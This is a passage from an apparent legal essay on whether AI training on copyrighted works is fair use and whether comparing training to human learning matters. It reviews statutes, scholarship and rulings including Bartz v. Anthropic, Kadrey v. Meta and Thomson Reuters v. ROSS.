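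In *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, Ueno dates Japan's broad exception for text and data mining to 2009, long before the current disputes over chatbots. He also examines official guidance from March 2024, which separates three questions: whether training infringes copyright, whether AI-generated content infringes it, and whether such content can itself be copyrighted. A legislature that separates these questions can permit training without deciding that anyone, human or machine, owns the output.

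Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using a work as an example to improve how a computer program functions. The Act gives the example of using images to train a program to recognise images. Here too the copier is a person, who is trying to improve the program. Businesses can use the exception for commercial purposes, and contracts cannot exclude it. The copier must have lawful access to the work and may share the copies only for limited purposes, such as letting others verify the results.

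These statutes show that a legal system can allow training without relying on the analogy. They are less useful to an American judge, who has no such exception to apply and must justify the result under the four general factors of fair use.

### A firm that copies 1,000 novels

Suppose an American firm buys 1,000 copyrighted novels, scans them and trains a model to write fiction. None of its employees reads the scans. The novelists sue. If the court awards the maximum of $150,000 for each book, the firm owes $150 million.

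The firm's lawyer could argue by analogy that the model studied the novels as a young writer would and now produces stories of its own. To accept this, the court has to identify a likeness between the model and a young writer that matters to copyright, and explain why a reader's freedom to learn includes a freedom to copy. A student who photocopied all 1,000 novels to study them would probably be infringing, as Texaco was when its researchers copied articles, so the model's resemblance to a student is not enough to justify the firm's copying.

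In a later dispute over who wrote one of the model's stories, the court could still hold that the model was not an author, but it would have to distinguish its earlier statement that the model was like a writer.

The lawyer could instead argue non-expressive use, on the grounds that nobody read the scans and the model's stories do not repeat the novels. The court then has to accept that copyright is about communication with human audiences, and look at evidence of what the model produces. If the novelists show that the model can reproduce long passages from ten of the books, the firm needs another defence for copying those passages, but it keeps this one for the other 990 books. The court makes no finding about whether the model learned, understood or created anything, so its judgment would be of little use to someone seeking rights for the model. The court must also accept the imbalance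 that Grimmelmann described, in which a student who photocopied twenty of the novels to read them could be liable when the firm was not.

*Fair Learning* argues that the court should ask what the firm wanted from the books. A firm that only needed examples of English grammar could have used almost any text, but one that wanted its model to write fiction probably chose novels for the way novelists write.

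### Models trained to use expression

The main objection to these defences is that developers train generative models to use expression. The developer of a fiction-writing model wants it to learn pacing, dialogue and turns of phrase, so it seems wrong to say that the copying has nothing to do with what copyright protects.

Lemley and Casey concede much of this. Their example is MuseNet, an OpenAI system released in 2019 that could turn a few seconds of one song into a full piece in another musician's style. They accept that such systems copy "expression for expression's sake" and may compete with the works they copied, which makes fair use harder to establish. In 2021 they could still describe most machine learning as copying works for purposes other than their expression. The systems they set aside as harder cases, which write, draw and compose, are now at the centre of the litigation.

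*Fair Learning* suggests that training might be fair even when a system learns from protected expression, if courts separate learning from output. People learn music by singing songs and literature by reciting poems, so perhaps a machine should also be free to learn from expression. The argument from unprotected ideas doesn't cover this kind of learning, so for generative models *Fair Learning* may need the human-learning analogy after all. If it does, it is open to the same appeal to consistency as Alsup's order.

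Sag's reply distinguishes new expression from the expression in the works the developer copied. He asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a cup of coffee and compared the result with pictures of coffee cups in its training data. The new cup was white, round and single-handled like many of the others, but he could find no training image that it closely resembled. Stable Diffusion had produced a picture without showing any particular photographer's picture to new viewers. On this view, a model that writes original stories still makes non-expressive use of the novels it was trained on.

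Sag recognises exceptions. Image models can reproduce Snoopy because the character looks much the same in every training picture. A model may also be an exception if it memorises heavily and its developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small number of copyrighted works. That could apply to the firm with 1,000 novels, especially if it used them to adapt an existing model.

The reply is convincing on whether a model passes on the original authors' expression, but it does not settle the question of competition. The systems in the older cases produced search results or plagiarism reports, which nobody would read instead of a novel. People might well read a model's stories instead of the books it trained on. Sag answers that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such, and the Justice Department took the same position in a September 2026 court filing. According to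 *Training on Trial* (2026), however, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* entertained a theory that AI-generated works could harm authors by diluting the market.

If the novelists win on that ground, the firm will have to pay damages or license their books. The model will still be the firm's property, with no more rights than if the firm had won.

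## The argument that training is not like human learning

Lemley and Casey may need the human-learning analogy to defend models that learn from an author's expression. Critics who hold the third view would reject the analogy, partly because human learners have less freedom to copy than it assumes. If these critics are right, a judge has no reason to compare a model with a reader, and nobody can later cite the comparison to argue that the model should have rights.

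Part of the complaint is about engineers' use of words such as "learn", "memorize" and "hallucinate" to describe models. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2023) warn in the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that such words can lead people to assume that a system uses the same thought processes as a human. Michiel Smit, a legal scholar at Leiden University, traces the main disputes over AI and copyright to a few metaphors. But a loose metaphor can still point to a real likeness, so to defeat the analogy, critics have to identify a difference that matters under copyright law.

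### The student and the library

The U.S. Copyright Office argued in its May 2025 report on AI training that training is not like human learning. It was replying to commenters who said that training is inherently transformative because it resembles human learning.

The Copyright Office's legal objection is that fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn. A student cannot copy all the books in a library to educate herself. She has to buy them or borrow copies that someone lawfully acquired. The Office sees no reason to allow more copying "simply because it is done by a computer".

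It also objects on factual grounds that people keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they read, filtered through their personalities and memories, while training involves perfect copies that a machine can analyse almost instantly. The resulting model can create "at superhuman speed and scale".

The legal objection is the stronger of the two, since resembling someone who would be infringing is no defence. But the example counts less against a developer that buys its books, as Anthropic did with millions of print copies. That developer has paid for access, as the student must, and has to justify only the further copies that training requires.

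The factual objection mistakenly compares the imperfect impressions a reader has after reading with the perfect copies a developer has before training. A student also starts with a perfect copy, the printed book. Her memory corresponds to the model's weights, which mostly hold patterns and sometimes hold whole passages. The clearest difference is that the developer, unlike the student, made its own copies.

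Although the Office rejected the analogy, it wrote that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative", because a model that corrects grammar and translates emails serves a different purpose from a novel such as *The Big Sleep*. It considered it much less transformative to train a model on sound recordings so that it can produce new recordings for the same listeners.

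Courts do not have to follow the report, but a judge who finds the student example persuasive can use it. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), the Office released a pre-publication version one day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and one day before it reportedly fired the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter. The timing does not affect whether the student example is sound.

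### Rights built around human limits

The Office took its point about superhuman speed partly from Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University. In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, Brauneis (2024) starts by observing that human authors buy copies of the works they learn from, share the cost of copies with others, or put up with advertisements. Copyright law gives them no general exemption for learning, even if they never write anything that resembles what they read.

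Brauneis thinks that people and machines both learn to make expressive choices, such as how to write short, sharp sentences. He uses this similarity against the developers, arguing that if a person has to pay for the books she learns from, a company that trains a model on them should pay too.

He doubts that training is equivalent to reading. Defenders of training argue for what he calls "perceptual parity", the idea that the law should disregard a copy that a computer needs only in order to do what a reader does freely.

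Brauneis's answer depends on how the US Copyright Act divides up an owner's rights. The Act tightly controls the reproduction and distribution of copies. It restricts displays and performances much less, leaving private performances alone and allowing many exceptions for public ones. Brauneis thinks this division makes sense only because people remember so little of what they see and hear. If everyone had near-perfect memory, anyone who had seen a page once could reread it at will. Showing someone a page would then be as good as giving her a copy, and Congress might never have left private showings unrestricted.

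He gives music streaming as a real example. A service that lets listeners choose each song must negotiate licences with the owners of the recordings, while a service that chooses for them can get easier terms. This is because a listener who can replay and pause a song whenever she likes has little need to own it.

Training uses far more text than a person could read. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-4 in three months on about 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 10 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 76,000 years to read that much. Many people could divide up the reading, but Brauneis points out that they would need lasting copies to make sure they were all reading the same thing.

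Brauneis also uses image models as an example. To teach a model to find a picture in visual noise, a program makes a series of increasingly noisy versions of each training image. An improved method from 2021 uses about fifty stages, and the original typically remains recognisable in more than half of them. Brauneis accepts that these versions may be too short-lived to count as copies in law, but he treats them as evidence that the machine analyses each image with a consistency that people could achieve only by working from copies.

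He adds that human readers can feel something about a work, remember the feeling and act on it. A musician puts a song online for free in the hope that listeners will like it and pay for a concert, which a training program never does. Ed Newton-Rex, a former executive at Stability AI, makes a similar point in remarks that the Copyright Alliance quotes. He says creators knew that other people would learn from their work and took this into account, but they never agreed to let machines learn from it and compete with them.

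The argument from expectations is weaker than the argument from human limits. Few authors expected Google to scan their books either, and a court excused the scanning. However, the court reached its decision by examining the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, without needing the analogy to human learning. As Brauneis notes, it did not say that Google's computers were only reading.

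### Sketches, song files and stored books

Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia University, gave a blunter answer in an interview that the Copyright Alliance quotes: "I reject that analogy. Because a human being is not a machine." She went on to explain that an art student may sketch Velázquez's *Las Meninas* for private study without being called an infringer, but AI systems copy "on a massive scale". Ginsburg is more generous to human learners than the Copyright Office is, since she accepts that they sometimes copy without permission. Because her objection rests on scale, it is weaker against systems trained on fewer works.

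The Authors Guild, which represents writers, reacted to Judge Alsup's order in similar terms. In Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*, it called the analogy "fundamentally flawed" because people do not "make digital copies of every book they read and store them forever". The remark about storage is a better objection to Anthropic's permanent library than to training, and Alsup had already refused to excuse the pirated part of that library. In its own statement, *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Guild criticises the order without mentioning human learning. It objects that Alsup misread precedent on converting works from one format to another and ignored the existing market for training licences.

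Barbara Bruni, a copyright lawyer, explains in *Training on Trial* why the analogy can influence a ruling. A judge who thinks of training as reading will tend to see the copies as mere preparation and look at what the model produces. If the output is new, there seems to be little to object to, even though copyright law normally gives owners control over the copying itself.

She argues that courts have resisted comparisons of this kind before. MP3.com bought thousands of CDs, copied them to its servers and let customers who owned the same CDs stream the music. It said it was only helping people listen to their own records elsewhere, but the court found that the copies on its servers infringed copyright. ReDigi ran a market for "used" iTunes files, and an appeals court held that the right to resell a record does not extend to a digital file, because sending the file creates a new copy.

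These cases support Bruni's claim that judges should look at the copying. They do not show that training copies are unlawful, because MP3.com and ReDigi both delivered the original songs to listeners, which a developer does not do when it copies a song into a training set.

Bruni and Brauneis disagree about what the analogy implies for pirated books. Bruni regards Alsup's refusal to excuse the pirated library as the analogy's logical extension, since a scholar cannot make a stolen source legitimate by writing something original. Brauneis warns that the analogy could instead excuse piracy. Reading a pirated book is not infringement, so if training counts as reading, it should not matter where the books came from. Because the analogy can support either result, it gives a judge little guidance. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) suggests that the difficulty arises partly because a generative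 system can resemble a search engine, a library and an author at once, so a court that accepts only one comparison will miss relevant similarities.

### The charge of inconsistency

Critics also accuse developers of describing a model as a learner when they defend training and as a machine when asked who is responsible for it. For example, after record labels sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, compared its training to a child learning to write rock songs by listening to rock music. Udio said both that its model had "listened" to music as students do and that Udio was just a new tool for creators, according to The Decoder's *AI music startup Suno fights back against lawsuit*. IAPP's *Why friction around AI copyright liability is likely to continue* quotes a critic who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of planning to blame their users in their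 dispute with the New York Times.

Taken by themselves, a developer's claims that its model learns and that it is only a tool are consistent, because a model, like the parrot that learns a copied song, can learn without being held responsible for anything.

The claim that AI systems learn as people do conflicts with the claim that they are tools when learning is supposed to bring a permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview that people can read the internet and learn, and that in the same way "AI should be allowed to read the internet and learn". Taken literally, this gives the permission to the AI system, but a tool cannot hold a permission. If Altman meant that OpenAI should be allowed to copy the internet, he still needed to explain why a company may do so when a student may not.

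Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, gives a consistent version in *AI is a Tool, Not a Separate Species*. He argues that just as someone allowed to build a house may use a hammer, someone allowed to read web pages and write about them should be free to use AI to do so. Ng accepts that people and software process information very differently, so he compares only their inputs and outputs. The argument doesn't require the model to have rights, because the freedom belongs to the person using it.

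But a person's freedom has limits, and under Ng's version of the analogy they would also apply to AI. In *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, David Atkinson, a researcher at Georgetown's law school, argues that if learning excuses copying, it should excuse human copying even more readily, since people memorise less and produce fewer competing works. He sees three choices: exempt both people and AI, which he thinks would destroy copyright; exempt only people; or exempt neither, which he prefers. He leaves out the approach courts take in fair use cases, which is to excuse some copying for some purposes. Google could scan a library to build a search engine, for example, but that did not entitle its employees to read the scans for free.

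A more serious tension concerns which people are responsible, because calling a model a tool does not settle whose tool it is. A music company that claims the benefit of training needs some reason to blame the user when the model reproduces a famous song. Ng's reason is that a customer who uses a cloud service to distribute pirated files is normally the one at fault. The comparison is weaker for a company that chose the training data itself. Either way, the dispute is between the company and its users, and neither side needs to treat the model as a person.

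### Defenders' replies on scale and memory

Ng admits that scale is a weakness in his argument. He writes that people being allowed to breathe out carbon dioxide does not mean machines should be allowed to emit far more of it without restriction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, treats scale as a reason to permit training. Its reply to the Copyright Office, republished by Techdirt as *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, argues, as Lemley and Casey do, that getting permission from so many owners would be impractical, and adds that it would be impossible for smaller companies.

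The Foundation also accuses the Office of confusing training with what people later do with the model. Suppose a developer trains a model on millions of works, including a *Bridgerton* novel, and a customer then uses the model to write romances. The Foundation doubts that *Bridgerton* fans would accept these as substitutes, and it argues that competition from original books doesn't count against fair use anyway. Edward Lee (2025), in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, goes further, arguing that training becomes more transformative when it helps people produce new, non-infringing works.

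The Copyright Office relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which it reads as requiring courts to consider the ultimate purpose of the copying. Judge Vince Chhabria also had market effects in mind when he called the analogy to human learning "inapt" in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Defenders of the analogy have a fair point that a model's superhuman output concerns competition and would matter just as much if the model had learned exactly as a child does.

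Brauneis concedes that what a model retains may resemble what people remember, since both consist mostly of patterns. He cites an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made 175 million targeted attempts to extract training images from image generators and obtained 94 near-identical copies. Other models memorise more, and Brauneis takes systematic memorisation as a sign that a model exceeds human abilities. But he expects engineers to fix most verbatim copying in outputs, so critics would be unwise to rest their case on such copying.

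Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, has a more radical reply to the objection about exact copies. He argues that if nobody will ever consume the expression in a training copy, making the copy uses nothing that copyright protects, so there is no infringement and fair use never arises. Litigants on both sides assume otherwise. Under his argument, as under Sag's theory, developers don't need the human-learning analogy.

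### Personhood without the analogy

If the critics are right, the four-step argument from reader to plaintiff fails at its first step. AI systems could still become legal persons for other reasons. Forrest's case for AI rights depends on sentience, and Alexander and colleagues' depends on keeping the law coherent. Courts could reject the comparison between training and reading without weakening either case.

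A court's reasons for rejecting the human-learning analogy could matter more to AI personhood than the rejection itself. Atkinson writes that "laws exist for humans", and a judge who adopted that as a principle would have an argument against both the analogy and AI personhood. Atkinson uses it only to deny AI companies special treatment. As a general rule it would need considerable defence, because companies also hold legal rights.

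Objections about the amount of copying would apply even if an AI system were a legal person. A system that copied 10 trillion words to learn from them would exceed human limits just as far as OpenAI's training program did. Texaco was a legal person, and it lost its case over photocopied articles.

Brauneis's point about feeling is different because it depends on what AI systems are like. He says that no computer has an aesthetic reaction to a work "as far as we know". If a future system enjoyed a novel, remembered enjoying it and chose to buy the sequel, one of his two reasons for not calling it a reader would no longer apply. The same evidence would support an argument that the system had interests of its own.

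## How much the training rulings depend on the analogy

If a judge excuses training partly because a model resembles a reader, the comparison matters to later cases mainly if the ruling depended on it, because later courts can easily set aside a remark that made no difference to the result. One rough test is to delete every sentence that compares training with human learning and check whether the remaining reasons still support the ruling. This test covers only the judge's written reasons, which may not be what actually persuaded the judge. It also helps to ask whom the judge describes as using the books, because a right to use them would belong to that user.

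### Readers, writers and schoolchildren in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In the June 2025 order that he wrote for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Alsup compared Claude or its training with people in five places:

- In his account of the facts, he described Claude's replies as "mimicking human reading and writing".
- Under the first fair use factor, the purpose of the copying, he wrote that Anthropic trained its models to respond to text "as if it were a human reading prompts and writing responses".
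- Also under the first factor, he answered the authors' own comparison with teaching a person to read and write. He imagined someone who reads all the modern classics, memorises them and imitates a blend of their best writing, and said that this would not violate the Copyright Act.
- He ended his discussion of training under that factor with the reader who aspires to be a writer.
- Under the fourth factor, the effect on the market, he compared training a model with teaching schoolchildren to write well.

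The first two passages describe what the finished product does, and deleting them would change nothing. The others are part of his argument.

Even without the analogy to human learning, Alsup had substantial reasons for finding training transformative. Anthropic used the books to map statistical relationships between pieces of text, so that its models could produce new text in response to new inputs. He considered this use "orthogonal" to anything a copyright owner could rightly expect to control. The authors also did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work. Anthropic had placed filtering software between its users and the models, and Alsup compared this to Google's limits on how much of a scanned book its search tool would show. He raised the lack of infringing output again under the third and fourth fair use factors, and wrote that if the outputs had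 infringed, the authors "would have a different case".

The comparison matters more in Alsup's answer to the complaint that Anthropic had trained on the authors' creative choices. He accepted much of their evidence, including that Anthropic valued books for their expression and wanted "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of". He also assumed that its models had memorised the authors' works almost word for word. He responded by comparing the models to the imagined person who memorises the classics. Without this comparison, he could still have relied on the rule that copyright does not cover methods and principles, which he illustrated with decisions on storytelling elements and chord progressions.

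That rule explains why Claude may write in a style it picked up from thousands of books, but not why Anthropic may keep compressed copies of whole books inside a model. A person's memory of a novel is not legally a copy, so comparing the model with a person understates the problem. But Alsup excused these copies for a separate reason, which was that they shared the transformative purpose of training if training reasonably required them.

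Alsup did not use the comparison under the third factor, the amount copied. The authors argued that Anthropic could have trained its models without their books. He accepted this but replied that copying only has to be reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary. Each model needed billions of words, so even if books made up only a small part of the training set, Anthropic would have needed hundreds of thousands of them.

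The comparison matters most under the fourth factor. The authors said that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed they were right but dismissed the harm, reasoning that their complaint was no different from one about schools teaching children to write. Without that comparison, his reasoning rests on the general principle that copyright does not protect authors from competition, supported by *Sega v. Accolade*, the case about making games for Sega's console. Whether that principle also protects a competitor that benefits from an author's expression is a harder question than the comparison makes it seem.

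Alsup's result therefore stands without the analogy, though with less support under the fourth factor. It would be more vulnerable if a higher court rejected the principle about competition. Without that principle, Alsup would probably have had to let the authors' claim over training go to trial, because he had assumed that the flood of new works would come.

Alsup consistently treated Anthropic as the user of the books. Following the Supreme Court, he asked what "the user" had done with the original works, and he called that user "the copyist". The models are the grammatical subject of the sentence about the aspiring writer, but Alsup called them "Anthropic's LLMs" and drew no conclusion about their rights.

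### Bought and pirated books

Alsup ruled separately on the library from which Anthropic took its training texts. Human learning had no part in either half of that ruling.

Judge Alsup held that scanning the print books Anthropic had bought was fair use because each digital file replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed. The number of copies stayed the same, and the files took up less space and were easier to search. Anthropic had argued more broadly that building the library was part of training.

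Alsup found that all four fair use factors counted against Anthropic for the seven million pirated copies. Anthropic had kept books it had decided never to train on, and every pirated copy replaced one it could have bought. Its lawyer conceded at the hearing that "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and take any textbook. Alsup added that the Copyright Act contains no "carveout" for AI companies.

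He could have used the comparison here too, since he had already noted that readers may have to pay to get a text. He did not need it, because he could point to lost sales.

Judge Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library. Anthropic asked for an immediate appeal and a pause in the case. In August 2025 Alsup (2025) refused the pause, writing that the remaining fair use issues should go to trial first so that the appeals court would have more to work from than Anthropic's "self-serving and sanitized declarations". The following month Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims over pirated books, and the trial never took place.

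### Why Judge Chhabria called the analogy inapt

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court, the Northern District of California, also ruled for an AI developer but rejected the comparison. The case was *Kadrey v. Meta* (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025), in which thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of those books from shadow libraries, websites that offer free downloads of works regardless of copyright.

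Chhabria called Alsup's comparison to teaching schoolchildren "inapt." He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought Alsup had used the comparison to brush aside market effects, which Chhabria considered the most important of the four fair use factors.

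Chhabria also addressed a version of the analogy from a group of copyright professors on the authors' side. They argued that a model training on a book is akin to a person reading it, so Meta had used the books for the same purpose as any other reader, which would make the use less transformative. Chhabria added his own comparison, to a professor who copies a book for a student to learn from.

He rejected both for two reasons. First, a model predicts missing words, checks its guesses and repeats this billions or trillions of times, which "is not how a human reads a book." Second, Meta was building a tool that anyone could use to write or develop software, which could multiply creative expression far more than teaching individual students does.

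The second reason is stronger. A student who covered up words in a novel and tried to guess them would be studying in an odd way, but she would still be using the novel to learn. A court can judge Meta's purpose better by what it built with the books than by its training technique.

Chhabria's rejection of the human-learning analogy helped Meta under the first factor but made things harder for AI developers under the fourth. In both California cases, someone on the authors' side used the analogy, which people usually treat as the industry's argument, to argue that training was an ordinary use of a book. Meta's position would have been weaker if Chhabria had agreed with the professors who argued this.

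Judge Chhabria also rejected Meta's argument that it had used only the unprotected parts of the books. He wrote that models learn from word order, word choice and grammar, which are how people express their ideas. He distinguished the Google Books case because Google's search database would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas Llama had to be trained on good writing. This is a serious difficulty for the theory of non-expressive use. Chhabria still found Meta's use "highly transformative", because people read the authors' books for entertainment or education and use Llama to edit emails, translate and do many other tasks. A court can evidently reject both the analogy and Meta's argument about unprotected elements and still excuse the training.

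### Market dilution and Meta's victory

Chhabria thought companies that train on copyrighted works without permission would lose in most cases. His main reason was market dilution, the harm authors suffer when a model makes it easy to produce huge numbers of competing works, even if none of them infringes copyright.

Suppose a company trains a model on biographies, and people use it to produce new ones cheaply. Chhabria doubted that this would hurt sales of Robert Caro's famous volume on Lyndon Johnson, but he expected it to hurt lesser-known biographies of Johnson. Readers who want Agatha Christie will keep buying her books, but the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. Gardening books and news articles seemed to him more exposed to this harm than literary novels.

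Meta and its supporters replied that only infringing outputs should count under the fourth factor, and they could cite Matthew Sag's work in support. Chhabria answered that a machine-written romance substitutes for a human-written one when a reader buys it instead, whether or not it copies the human-written book. Courts had seldom worried about this kind of competition because earlier cases usually involved a single new work, which could do little damage. He added that *Sega v. Accolade* did not settle the matter because Accolade's games had not benefited from any creative expression in Sega's code.

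On his theory, a court should compare the actual market with one in which models exist but were not trained on copyrighted books. If a model trained only on out-of-copyright works could flood the market with romances just as well, then copying the newer books would not be the cause of the harm.

Meta won because the authors had hardly made this argument. They relied on two others:

- They said that Llama could reproduce passages from their books. But Meta had trained its models not to do so, and neither side's expert could get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books.
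- They said that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria called this circular, because any copyright owner can say that a defendant should have paid for the very use in dispute.

The thirteen authors who sued Meta did not raise market dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment. Meta's expert had found no noticeable effect on sales of their books after the release of Llama 3. The authors responded with a short passage in an expert report about machine-written books on Amazon, but it did not show that Llama could write such books or that those books competed with theirs. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, also attributes the outcome to missing evidence of dilution. Chhabria conceded that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality".

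Removing the analogy from *Kadrey* would not change Meta's victory, because Chhabria had rejected it. The decision is more useful for checking whether *Bartz* depends on the analogy. Both judges found training highly transformative, Alsup with the analogy and Chhabria without it, which suggests that the finding on the first fair use factor does not depend on it. They disagreed about whether competing works count as market harm, and on that issue Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write.

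The two judges also disagreed about pirated books, for reasons unrelated to how models learn. Chhabria thought a court should judge a download by its ultimate purpose. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries. He did not decide the authors' separate claim that Meta had shared some of their books with others while downloading them.

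Chhabria treated Meta as the user of the books and called its models "innovative tools". He also wrote that copyright law cares above all about preserving "the incentive for human beings to create". Nobody had asked him to decide whether a model could be an author, but an opponent of AI authorship could quote that line because it implies that machine-written books threaten copyright's purpose.

### The headnotes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

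In the third American case, the developer, a start-up called Ross Intelligence, lost in a Delaware trial court in February 2025 and again in the Third Circuit in September 2026. Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes to train a legal search engine.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, was an appeals judge sitting temporarily in the lower court. ABA Journal's *Copyright Law* reports that he changed his mind about the case before ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that the copying was not fair use.

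According to Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the Third Circuit, Ross hired LegalEase to produce about 25,000 memos as training material. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from court opinions in response. The drafters labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant so that the program could learn which passages answer which questions. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

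One of Ross's own experts identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording the questions closely followed. Bibas compared these headnotes with the questions and the original opinions. For 2,243 of them, he decided that no reasonable juror could doubt that the drafters had copied the headnote rather than the opinion.

People did this copying. They read the headnotes, understood them and rewrote them as questions for a new purpose, and the court still found infringement. Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for their copying. Even if Ross had persuaded the court that its software learned as people do, the comparison would have helped it little, because people are not free to copy headnotes either.

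Both courts emphasised that Ross's search engine was not generative AI. Bibas wrote that "only non-generative AI is before me today." Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, calls this distinction murky and criticises Bibas for not engaging with the decisions that had excused plagiarism checkers and the scanning of library books. This criticism has some force. If training is lawful because the system writes new text, a search engine that shows users none of the copied material seems to get worse treatment than a chatbot that competes with authors.

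### The Third Circuit's footnote on machine learning

Before the rest of the case was finished, Bibas asked the Third Circuit to decide whether Westlaw's material was original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of the headnotes was fair. In its summary for the court, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, Ross asked about its own "internal use" of the headnotes and claimed no freedom on behalf of its software.

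Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, came closer to a human comparison when he explained the technology to the judges in June 2026. He said that artificial intelligence in the general sense had existed for a long time and covered "anything human does", such as tic-tac-toe (transcript filed with the Third Circuit, 2026). He described Ross's system as newer and built with deep learning.

Montgomery-Reeves nevertheless treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case. In her summary, Ross lost on fair use because it competed directly with Thomson Reuters and had a very similar purpose. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

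Neither of those reasons depends on how the software learned, though the opinion does use the vocabulary of learning. In a footnote, the court defined AI as technology in which "a software program analyzes data to learn how to perform a task". The developer supplies examples of inputs paired with outputs, and the program improves by analysing enough of them, "effectively learning to recognize patterns".

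The footnote defines learning as getting better at a task by processing examples. It does not compare the program with a student or a reader, and it did not help Ross. The court could say that the program learned and still hold Ross liable for the copying.

Commentators have drawn different lessons from the decision. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, thinks the court cared about what Ross's model was for, not that a model was involved. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the reasoning to reach chatbots. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That criticism is about whether a short statement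 of a legal rule deserves protection at all, a question that would matter just as much if Ross had printed the headnotes in a book.

Brinsa's reading fits the California cases too. Claude, Llama and Ross's search engine all learned, in the footnote's sense, from copyrighted text. The courts reached different results after looking at what each company had built and whether it competed with the originals in a way copyright law forbids.

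### Lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

Two foreign courts have looked more closely at what a model contains after training. They ruled a week apart in November 2025.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a form of copying, even though the words existed in the models only as numerical values. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

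In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training, but the High Court still had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Judge Joanna Smith held that it was not, because the model's weights neither stored nor reproduced them. She described the weights as the product of patterns and features the model had learned in training.

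OpenAI and Smith both said that models learn patterns, but OpenAI's argument failed and Smith's succeeded because the courts made different findings about storage. The Munich court could point to lyrics that the model reproduced, whereas Smith found no photographs in the weights. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models contained copies but excused them because of their purpose. The Munich court could not do the same because German law has no general fair use defence, and the court held that the German exception for text and data mining does not cover memorised works.

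### The pending case against OpenAI

The next major American ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, where The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. Stein is also hearing related claims against OpenAI and Microsoft from other news publishers and from authors. News publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

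Both sides have asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, or at least to refuse the other side's request. Microsoft argues that training the model behind its Copilot assistant was lawful (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*), and the Justice Department supports the fair use defence (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organisations reply that the companies want to copy entire articles freely (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). Stein had not ruled when Rijo reported on the case on 2 November 2026.

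OpenAI has published extracts from 20 supporting briefs, but none from the publishers' side. In one of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association argues that developers copy works to analyse them, not for the works "to be consumed or distributed". If Stein accepts this, he can excuse training without the human-learning analogy by following the Google Books decision, which binds him because it came from the appeals court above his own. He would then have to answer Chhabria's point that a language model, unlike a search index, needs good writing to work well.

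Stein's case could test the analogy more severely than *Bartz* did. Alsup could rely on the fact that nobody accused Claude of giving users infringing text, but the Times's original complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from its articles. If Stein finds that this happened often, comparing the model with a reader will not help OpenAI much, since a person who recites whole newspaper articles to paying customers may be infringing too.

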